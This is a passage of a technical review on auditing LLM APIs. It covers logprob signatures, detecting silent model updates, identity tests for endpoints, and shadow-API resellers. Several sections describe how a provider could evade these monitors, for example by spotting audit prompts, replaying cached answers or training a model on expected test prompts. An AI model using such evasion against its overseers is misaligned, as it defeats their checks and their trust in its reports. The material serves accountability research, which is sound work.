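If the provider changes only the earlier layers, the ellipse stays the same and the check still succeeds. The third party then can't tell whether the answer came from the version that passed a safety review or from a later one with weaker safeguards.

The public can't do the check because the ellipse has to stay secret. Anyone who has it can easily forge a signature by choosing a point on it and calculating the matching logprobs. This is also why the signature doesn't protect against forgery for open-weight models. For closed models, outsiders have to trust the third party to keep the ellipse secret and not to invent evidence.

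Digital signatures, another standard cryptographic tool, avoid this problem by using two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with a public one. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) use digital signatures in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* to build a text watermark. It is meant to stop forgers from writing text that passes as watermarked but is far from anything the model produced. Lin and colleagues say current watermarks offer limited protection against such false attribution, although Finlayson and colleagues list text watermarks as forgery-resistant.

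Finlayson and colleagues accept that a standard authentication code would be more secure than the ellipse, but they claim that the ellipse doesn't require the provider to change anything. That advantage mostly disappears in their own example. It depends on a law that makes providers deposit their ellipses and on an API that returns at least $d$ logprobs per position, while OpenAI's API returns at most 20. A law could just as well require providers to sign every reply, together with its prompt and date, using standard cryptography. This would also expose spliced answers and missing prompts.

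The ellipse is more useful for outputs that nobody signed at the time. If a customer or researcher has kept complete lists of logprobs, a court could years later order the provider to disclose the final layer and have the lists checked against it, as long as the provider had kept that version of the model.

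## Detecting that a served model has changed

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update and reversed it within four days. The model's name hadn't changed, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses this case to argue that a model's name does not reliably identify the model a customer is getting.

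Providers' announcements are an incomplete record of model changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documents of nine companies that sell access to models. Eight publish release notes, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) document changes in the behavior of versions already on sale, and two flag changes that affect safety. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive documented releases in nineteen months.

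OpenAI's "system fingerprint" label doesn't help much either. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 69,600 times across six OpenAI model names. They received between 37 and 223 different labels per name, even for dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. No label accounted for more than 19 percent of the responses for its model name. A customer who treated every new label as a new model would get constant false alarms.

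### Reading the type of update from the image

Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2024 that customers could use the model image to learn what kind of update a provider had made. The table gives the evidence for each of their four cases.

| What changes | Likely explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | No update | Not tested |
| The logits but not the image | A new hidden prompt, or retraining that leaves the final layer alone | Follows from the geometry, not tested |
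| The image, but only in a few dimensions | A low-rank update | Proposed, with no working method |
| The whole image | Full retraining | Shown on checkpoints of Pythia-70M |

The second case follows from $\ell = Wh$. A hidden prompt changes the vector $h$ but not the final layer $W$, so the new logits still lie in the image of $W$.

The low-rank case concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The developer adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing matrix instead of adjusting every number in it, so the final layer becomes $W + AB$, where $A$ has only $r$ columns. Every new logit list is then a weighted sum of the columns of $W$ and $A$. If a customer stacks outputs from before and after the update, the combined set spans at most $d + r$ dimensions, whereas it would normally span $2d$ after full retraining.

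In the four-token example, changing the last row of $W$ from (1, −1) to (1, 0) is an update with $r = 1$. The old and new images together span three dimensions, while two unrelated planes would span four. For a width of 4,096 and $r = 8$, the old and new images would together span 4,104 dimensions, compared with 8,192 for unrelated images.

Finlayson and colleagues left it to future work to find a practical way of detecting LoRA updates. Counting dimensions might not be enough, because the updates are often so small that rounding error could hide the extra dimensions. Developers also often apply LoRA only to the attention layers, which leaves the final layer unchanged, so the update would look like a new hidden prompt.

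Cost is the larger obstacle. Collecting a model's image has been much more expensive since the 2024 patches, and a list of the top 20 token scores is far too short to test an output against that image, so customers need a check that works with fewer scores.

### Why identical requests get different logprobs

The logprobs for a prompt vary even when nobody has changed the model, so the simplest check, saving them and looking for any difference the next day, fails.

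Servers process many customers' requests together in batches. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order affects the result. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds their sum to 1.00, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Successive requests may also reach different types of graphics processor, which do arithmetic slightly differently.

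Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the variation they found at OpenAI is enough to defeat methods that treat a model's outputs as a stand-in for the model. But they counted labels and did not measure how much the outputs differed. Other researchers tracked GPT-4.1's logprobs for two weeks in August 2025 and found that each logprob fluctuated around an average, so a monitor can compare averages.

### Logprob tracking

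*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* turns this idea into a statistical test. The customer sends the one-letter prompt "x" repeatedly and requests a single output token with its top-k logprobs, then does the same in a later period. The test statistic is the average change in the tokens' mean logprobs:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens that appear in any of the lists, and $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the two periods. If a token is missing from a list, the test gives it the lowest logprob in that list, since its true value can't be higher.

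Suppose a customer sends "The soup is too" three times in each of two weeks and gets these top-2 lists.

| Response | Week 1, hot | Week 1, cold | Week 2, hot | Week 2, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.40 | −1.43 | −0.44 | −1.34 |
| Second | −0.41 | −1.40 | −0.45 | −1.32 |
| Third | −0.42 | −1.37 | −0.46 | −1.30 |
| Average | −0.41 | −1.40 | −0.45 | −1.32 |

The averages differ by 0.04 for "hot" and 0.08 for "cold", so $S$ is 0.06. The customer uses a permutation test to judge whether chance could produce a difference this large. If the model hasn't changed, it doesn't matter which week a response arrived in, so any other division of the six responses into two groups of three should give a similar $S$. For example, swapping the third response of week 1 with the first of week 2 gives 0.043.

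The six responses can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, counting the groups as distinct. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped reach 0.06, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and three responses per week cannot give a lower p-value. With ten per week, there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can fall to about 0.00001. In practice, software tries a random sample of the divisions.

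### How small a change it can detect

To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The versions range in steps from barely altered to ruined. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only text. One counts correct answers to 100 algebra questions from the MMLU exam, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares longer answers to 25 prompts. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that a comparison with an altered model gets a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

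| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking's overall lead over the algebra questions is small, and the intervals overlap. Its advantage is clearer for slight changes. Logprob tracking reliably detected the removal of 0.1 percent of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required the removal of about 6 percent and Model Equality Testing required half. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though all three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. One step of LoRA changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

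The choice of prompt hardly matters. A 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the shortest one, presumably because most changes to a model affect all its outputs a little.

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one answer to each prompt every hour. Each test in the benchmark used ten answers per prompt from each version, so a customer spending $0.14 a year would need ten hours to collect the answers from one version. The method is still about a thousand times cheaper than Model Equality Testing, because the same assumption applies to all three methods.

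Real services are probably noisier than the benchmark. The researchers imitated other customers' traffic by mixing in random requests, but ran everything on one type of processor.

### Suspected changes at commercial providers

The same researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. The other three occurred at xAI and Microsoft's Azure, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. Over the total monitoring time, the rate was about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year at the providers of open-weight models and 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Azure combined. A customer who picks an open-weight model for its stability should therefore not assume that a host will keep serving it unchanged.

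Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 appeared on the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so they may not be separate events. Another was probably cosmetic, because the tokens' names changed but their probabilities did not.

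The researchers compared each 24-hour period with the next and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations, so ordinary noise is unlikely to cause false alarms. A value of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. In the soup example, $S$ was only 0.06.

The threshold also means that the field study missed small changes like those the method detected in the benchmark. The study found no changes on the OpenAI endpoints it tested, which rules out large, lasting shifts in the answer to "x" but not a light round of fine-tuning.

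### Using prompts where two tokens are tied

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the output text, called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost equally likely.

At a temperature near 0, a model nearly always outputs its top token, so a small change to the model usually has no visible effect, but it can have a large one when the top two tokens are tied. Suppose these tokens have equal logits and the temperature is 0.01, so each appears half the time. If an update raises one logit by 0.05, that token's share rises to 99.3 percent. If its logit had already been 1 higher than the other's, it would have appeared practically every time both before and after the update.

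For two tokens, the strength of the signal in each sample, relative to the randomness of sampling, is

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens, $\delta$ is a small change in the gap between their logits, and $T$ is the temperature. With a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4, so the signal grows without limit as $T$ approaches 0. With a clear winner, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$ and the signal disappears. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version of this for any number of tokens.

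Two top tokens can easily have exactly the same logit because computers store logits coarsely. In the BF16 format, a logit between 16 and 32 has to be a multiple of 0.125. If logits could take any value, exact ties should almost never happen. When two tokens tie, the noise between requests determines which one is selected.

A customer also uses that noise to find border inputs. The customer sends many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeps those that get different answers. In the main setup, the customer records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check collects three new answers per input.

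In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues measured how far the token frequencies had moved between the two sets and averaged this over the prompts. The simplest rule would be to report a change whenever a token appears in only one set. However, three answers to a tied prompt all agree a quarter of the time, so with five prompts this rule would give a false alarm in about three checks out of four.

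On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. An improved version of Model Equality Testing at a temperature of 0 reached only 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

B3IT costs about the same per request as logprob tracking. Its total price is about 16 times as high because it covers 15 requests per hour instead of one.

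The researchers also used it on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. This gives the method at least one confirmed success, which the earlier field study lacked. It also shows that a provider can announce a change while customers' software keeps using the old name without any warning.

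### Do customers still need logprobs?

For many older and cheaper models, B3IT removes most of the need for logprobs to detect changes. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73 percent of 131 endpoints when they tried 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78 percent when they tried 2,000 and included reasoning models. Only 23 percent of the endpoints in the earlier survey returned logprobs. The samples aren't directly comparable, because the B3IT survey excluded free endpoints and those that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. In an earlier round, the method also found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though Anthropic has never offered logprobs.

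Changes are harder to detect in the newest closed models. B3IT needs a temperature near 0, which Anthropic's latest models and OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't allow when they reason. At a temperature of 1, the signal from a tied prompt is 10,000 times weaker than at 0.01, so a customer would need roughly 10,000 times as many answers to detect the same small change. Hidden reasoning also prevents the customer from seeing the first token the model writes, which forced the researchers to give up on two endpoints. These models don't return logprobs while reasoning either, so neither of the two cheap methods works well on them.

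Logprobs can also help show whether an API is serving a model derived from a known one. Kim and Lee tested this in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, without choosing the prompts. A single logprob per output token was enough for useful screening across 182 model variants, but the signal vanished without logprobs.

In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin still asks providers to return logprobs, especially for open-weight models and models behind the frontier, where he sees no threat from model stealing. He also reports that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it. This is unexplained, though the software may have a special rule for 0. A monitor that uses only this setting could miss a change that affects ordinary requests, or report one that doesn't affect them.

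### Evading and obstructing the monitors

A provider could recognize the monitoring requests and keep answering them with the old model. An hourly request for one token in reply to "x" is easy to spot. The provider could also store the old model's answers to very short prompts and replay them. A customer can respond by using longer prompts and changing them from time to time, since storing answers to every possible prompt would take far too much memory. This costs more, but it is practical for logprob tracking because almost any prompt works.

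Ristea and Mavroudis describe a more determined provider, which trains its new model to give the old answers to the prompts it expects. They argue that no method based on test prompts can catch a provider that has optimized against those prompts. Keeping the prompts secret therefore matters more than the choice of statistic. B3IT has some protection because each model has its own border inputs and a customer can choose among many. The researchers found between 105 and 1,182 per model in the benchmark. A provider could still look for unusually short prompts sent repeatedly at a temperature of 0.

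Other obstacles may arise without any intent to deceive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. At the prices above, this raises the cost of hourly logprob tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year, an inconvenience at most. Legal terms could be a bigger deterrent. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking directly or include broad clauses against competitors that might cover it.

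### Changes that a first token can't reveal or explain

Both methods check only the first token of the answer to a few very short prompts, so they might miss some changes. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends a reply, and this might not affect the first token. The researchers consider such cases rare, because most changes to a model alter its parameters and so affect the first token too.

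That is reasonable for the model itself but less so for the service around it. Abraham and Bucknall point out that providers also update safety classifiers, search tools and the rules that route requests to different models. A new classifier that blocks questions about weapons would probably leave the answer to "x" untouched. A regulator who wants to know whether the safeguards are still in place would have to test them directly.

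A customer can't tell from a monitor's alarm what caused it, because new hardware, a software upgrade, a coarser number format and a retrained model can all shift the logprobs. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found a similar problem with a different text-only test, which could raise an alarm when only the settings around the model had changed.

For a customer whose software depends on the model, the cause of a change may not matter much. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The travel company with the failing booking assistant would want to know about such a fault as much as about a new model, and with an alarm it would know when to rerun its own tests.

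The cause of a change matters to a regulator or a customer with a contractual complaint, and more logprobs would help narrow it down. Twenty logprobs are enough to reveal a switch from FP32 to BF16 logits. With complete lists of logprobs, the 2024 proposal could distinguish new hardware from full retraining, because new hardware moves the outputs only slightly off the old image, while retraining moves the image itself.

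## Checking that an endpoint serves the model it names

To find out whether an endpoint serves the right model, a customer needs an identity check, which compares the endpoint with a trusted reference copy. Monitoring can show that the endpoint has changed since last month, but not whether it served the right model then. Sellers have a reason to cheat, since a small or compressed model costs less to run than the large one the customer is paying for.

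### What counts as the same model

Two hosts can run the same downloaded parameters and still return noticeably different text. Researchers disagree about which of these differences an identity check should allow.

The papers disagree most about whether a compressed copy still counts as the named model. Hosts often store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory, a technique called quantization. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) accepts a copy with 32 or 16 bits per parameter and counts anything coarser as a distortion. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats an undisclosed 8-bit copy as a substitute model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes 8-bit and even 4-bit copies among the versions an honest host might serve.

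The loss of quality from compression varies. When Cai and colleagues compressed Llama 3 70B to 8 bits, its score on the MMLU exam fell only slightly, from 78.2 to 77.8 percent. The much smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent.

A hidden system prompt can change every answer without changing the model's parameters. Sampling settings don't change the parameters either, and a strict rule about them can lead to the conclusion that a developer isn't serving its own model. The endpoint run by the developer of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, applies a "presence penalty," which lowers the logit of any token the model has already used. Mei and colleagues found that their test would have flagged this endpoint in 27 percent of audits if they hadn't allowed for such penalties.

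By one workable standard, an endpoint serves the named model if it runs the named parameters and the seller discloses anything else that matters to the customer, such as compression or added instructions. A test of the outputs can reveal a difference, but the customer also has to check what the seller disclosed. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine companies they tested disclosed changes that would alter a model's text.

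### Routing that the provider discloses

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and estimated that it would affect less than 5 percent of sessions.

The chat apps switch models by default and label the reply with the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. API customers have to turn switching on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each response names the model that answered, and a marker normally shows where one model took over from another. For about an hour after a switch, the API may send requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute. Those responses have no marker, but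 they still name the model that answered.

An auditor who ignored these labels would find Opus answering at a Fable endpoint and report a substitution that the provider had already disclosed. When routing is disclosed, the auditor has to test whether the label on each response is correct, which means sorting the responses by label before making any comparisons.

One of Fable's original safeguards covered requests about developing frontier language models. According to the first version of the system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, users would not see this safeguard, and Fable would not hand over to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting its internal vectors or lightly fine-tuning it. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's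 *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

AI researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

Outsiders knew about the hidden safeguard only because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page document. The safeguard affected 0.03 percent of traffic, so an audit of 200 typical requests would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one affected request. Customers also couldn't use the document to work out which answers to distrust.

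### Comparing samples of text

Model Equality Testing, which did poorly on the benchmark of slight changes, was one of the first identity checks to need only text. The customer sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy, collects several answers from each, and counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token. If the two sources are the same model, answers from different sources should be as similar as answers from one source. The test statistic is

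$$D = \bar{s}_{PP} + \bar{s}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{s}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{s}_{PP}$ and $\bar{s}_{QQ}$ are the average similarities within the reference sample and within the endpoint's sample, and $\bar{s}_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between them.

Suppose the reference copy completes "The soup is too" with "hot to eat" and "hot to serve", and the endpoint completes it with "cold to eat" and "cold to serve". The two reference completions match each other in two positions, and so do the two endpoint completions. Comparing each reference completion with each endpoint completion gives 2, 1, 1 and 2 matches, an average of 1.5, so $D$ is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If the models were identical, $D$ would average 0. The customer can then apply a permutation test, as in logprob tracking.

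Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. Across several kinds of compression and a watermark, the test's median power, the share of trials in which it detects a real difference, was 77.4 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit copies.

Complete swaps were easier to catch. The test detected every swap among 13 models, except some within the Llama family. Its power to distinguish Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B was 75 percent, and a host could save a lot of money by serving the smaller model instead of the larger one.

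In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. To pass, an endpoint had to match either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's published parameters. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. No audit cost more than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

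The failures show that the endpoints' text differed from that of Meta's models, but not why. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which could suggest a different model. But in the sample answers that Gao and colleagues printed, the reference copy attributed a book to different publishers and years, while Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year every time. The same model could produce that repetition if the endpoint ran it at a lower temperature than the 1 the researchers requested.

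### A provider that tries to pass the test

A dishonest host could try to avoid detection by serving a compressed copy that is hard to distinguish from the original, using a substitute model for only some requests, or recognizing audit questions and sending those to the real model. Cai and colleagues tested several detection methods with such a host in mind.

| Method | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
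| Training a classifier on the text | Eight compressed copies of four models | 49 to 52% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Asking the model what it is | 500 questions per model | Usually the right family, but under 5% correct on size or compression |
| Model Equality Testing | Llama 70B models mixed with their 8-bit copies | Close to the false-alarm rate when the copy wrote a fifth of the answers |
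| Benchmarks | Four exams, five models | Scores of original and compressed models mostly close |
| Exact match at a temperature of 0 | 100 prompts on commercial services | Answers never matched the local copy exactly |

The classifier's failure is specific to compression. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, the same approach distinguished unrelated models with about 98 percent accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80 percent accuracy.

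A host can also defeat some of these methods easily. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually made other models give that name. Benchmark questions are public, so a host can store the right answers or use the real model only for those questions. If the host doesn't reveal its temperature, it can blame a low benchmark score on the setting.

For smaller models, Model Equality Testing had a power below 20 percent even when the compressed copy wrote every answer, so a customer shouldn't rely on the test to catch compression. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power for a wider set of changes.

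Cai and colleagues consider comparing logprobs the strongest software-only method, but still not accurate enough. They ran the same model on two types of GPU and in two programs, and the logprobs differed slightly each time. The experiment measured how much noise an auditor has to allow for, not how often an auditor using logprobs would detect a substitute. A host can also refuse to return logprobs, or return genuine ones only when it recognizes an audit.

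### Scoring text under a local copy

Mei and colleagues, at TokenRhythm Technologies, designed API-TAIL to audit a host that substitutes another model part of the time and doesn't reveal its sampling settings. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts, then uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each token in those answers is.

A token's surprisal is its logprob without the minus sign. For an answer with tokens numbered $t$, the score is

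$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token the endpoint wrote, $H_t$ is the average surprisal the local copy would expect at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. In the soup example, the expected surprisal is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.65. "Salty" has a surprisal of 2.41, so it scores (2.41 − 0.83) / 0.65 = 2.4. An answer with two choices as unlikely as this one, at positions with the same probabilities, would score 3.4.

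An unusual temperature makes all the answers more surprising or all of them less surprising. API-TAIL removes most of this effect by trying 151 temperatures and keeping the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. But if a substitute model answers some of the requests, a few answers remain surprising at any temperature. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

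To decide how many is too many, the auditor generates honest answers on the local copy under 16 to 19 combinations of temperature, penalties, compression and other settings. For each combination, the auditor finds the count that is exceeded in only 5 percent of simulated audits, then uses the highest of these counts as the limit. In the four main tests, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

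Mei and colleagues checked 26 endpoints from apparently honest hosts and got false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of audits. They also simulated cheating by mixing a substitute's answers with the real model's. The table shows the share of simulated audits that detected the main substitute for each model. Short answers were up to 30 tokens long and generated at a fixed temperature, while long answers were up to 400 tokens and used the host's settings.

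| Advertised model and substitute | Answers | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous release | short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous release | long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a cheaper sibling | short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a cheaper sibling | long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

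Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. Models from other families were easier to detect. But the test almost always missed the previous Qwen release when it came from the developer's own platform, detecting none of the 10 percent mixtures with long answers and only 7 percent of the 25 percent mixtures.

Model Equality Testing detected no 10 percent mixtures of short answers when given 200 requests and the same allowance for honest settings. The researchers had reduced it to two answers per prompt, but it also detected nothing in a separate Qwen test with ten answers per prompt.

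Because of its tolerance, API-TAIL almost never flagged hosts that used 4-bit copies when the answers were short. It flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. A customer who mainly worries about compression would need a different test.

### Resellers of closed models

The reference copy is harder to get when a reseller claims to offer GPT-5 or Gemini. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to such models without documenting where they get it, often to customers in countries the makers don't serve. They found 17 of these services through the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them.

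The researchers audited 24 endpoints, eight models on each of three services, between September and December 2025. They bought reference answers from the model makers' official APIs. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of prompts and matches the answers to the closest entry in a database of known models.

| Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| The named model | 10 |
| The named model, but unusually far from the official endpoint's result | 3 |
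| Another model or version from the same company | 7 |
| A model from another company | 4 |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 45.8 percent, showed evidence of serving a different model from the one they named. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints that served the model they named 3 percent of the time. At that rate, fewer than one false alarm would be expected among 24 endpoints, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. But the trial covered only three such endpoints, and a reseller's hidden prompts or settings could cause errors that the trial didn't test for.

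Some of the matches are more credible than others. The case is fairly strong at one service, where answers sold as GPT-4o mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Model Equality Testing also found a difference, and the endpoint did badly on competition mathematics, as Qwen2.5-7B does. At two other services, endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, another small model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on the same mathematics test. A model of that size could hardly do so well. LLMmap always returns the closest model in its database, so the true source may not have been in it.

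Two of the seven matches within a company also make little sense as cost-cutting. LLMmap matched an endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5 mini to GPT-5. In both cases the match is the more expensive model, so LLMmap may have confused two related models.

Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model and the fingerprint matches another, but they state that this doesn't establish the operator's intent. A reseller may have bought access from someone who swapped the model. A fingerprint also doesn't prove which model is running.

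A matching fingerprint can also be misleading, because an endpoint may run the right model and still serve customers as badly as a substitute would. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's endpoint. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model but cut its reasoning short to save money.

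### What logprobs add to text

Text is usually enough to catch a complete swap to an unrelated model, so logprobs mainly make that check cheaper. Logprobs help more with detecting compression, where text-based methods often did no better than guessing. Logprob tracking detected much smaller changes than Model Equality Testing. An identity check will be less sensitive than that because the host and the auditor usually run the model on different hardware. It is still unclear how much sensitivity this difference removes.

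Sampling settings are much less of a problem if the API calculates logprobs before applying them, because the auditor can then compare the model's own probabilities without estimating the temperature. A hidden system prompt is still a problem, and the auditor could check the model image instead only if the API returned complete lists of logprobs.

Logprobs could help most when a host substitutes another model for only some requests, because each response can be judged separately. If a host sends 10 percent of requests to an unrelated model, 22 requests have a 90 percent chance of reaching it at least once, and its top-20 list should differ clearly from the named model's. API-TAIL needs about 200 text answers for the same purpose. This advantage would shrink if the substitute were a compressed copy, whose logprobs may differ from the original's by no more than normal noise, and would disappear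 if the host recognized the audit.

API-TAIL shows how useful logprobs are, although it needs none from the host because it gets them for the whole vocabulary from the local copy. When Mei and colleagues used only the top 20 tokens at each position, its power on long Qwen answers fell from 69 to 8 percent, because the tokens that reveal a substitute often rank far lower.

### Why closed models are harder to check

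An auditor can download an open-weight model and use that copy as the reference. With enough hardware, the auditor can generate any number of answers, try different settings and levels of compression, and score a host's text using the copy's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The developer can't change the downloaded copy, so the auditor can repeat the test years later.

An auditor checking a reseller of a closed model has to buy reference outputs from the model's maker. The auditor can then compare texts, as in the shadow API study. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also compares a reseller with the official API, using questions at the edge of what a model knows. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asks endpoints for random numbers and strings to identify the model and estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. But the auditor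 can't use API-TAIL, because that would require running the closed model over the reseller's text. OpenAI's old combination of "echo" and logprobs would have allowed a rough version, since a customer could submit the reseller's answer as a prompt and read the official model's logprobs for each token.

The maker's own endpoint is the hardest to check, because outsiders have nothing to compare it with. If the maker served a compressed copy from the first day, customers would take that copy for the real model, and resellers' endpoints would pass the check if they matched it. More logprobs would not solve this. The maker would have to give an auditor a trusted copy of the parameters, or use special hardware or cryptography to prove what it is running.

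## Publishing token rankings instead of probabilities

The token scores that could help outsiders check a closed model also reveal its final layer. In June 2026, Finlayson, Grivas, Ren and Swayamdipta proposed a compromise, in which an API lists the most probable tokens in order but leaves out their probabilities. In the soup example, it would return "hot, cold, salty" without the percentages. They showed that the list still carries a signature of the model if it is long enough, and that the final layer stays hidden if the list isn't too long.

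### Which orders a model can produce

The four-token example model has the logits $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$. The logit of token 1 is always halfway between those of tokens 3 and 4, so token 1 can never come first or last. Four tokens can be ordered in 24 ways, but this model can produce only eight of them, apart from ties. They are 3142, 3124, 3214, 2314 and their reverses, since changing the sign of $h$ reverses the order.

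Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) explain in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that the number of possible orders normally depends only on the vocabulary size and the width. The weights determine which orders are possible. A model with four tokens and a width of 2 can normally produce 12 orders. The example model produces fewer because its rows for tokens 1, 3 and 4 happen to lie on a straight line.

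Thomas Cover worked out the general count in 1967. If $Q(v, d)$ is the number of orders for $v$ tokens and a width of $d$, then

$$Q(v, d) = Q(v-1, d) + (v-1)\,Q(v-1, d-1)$$

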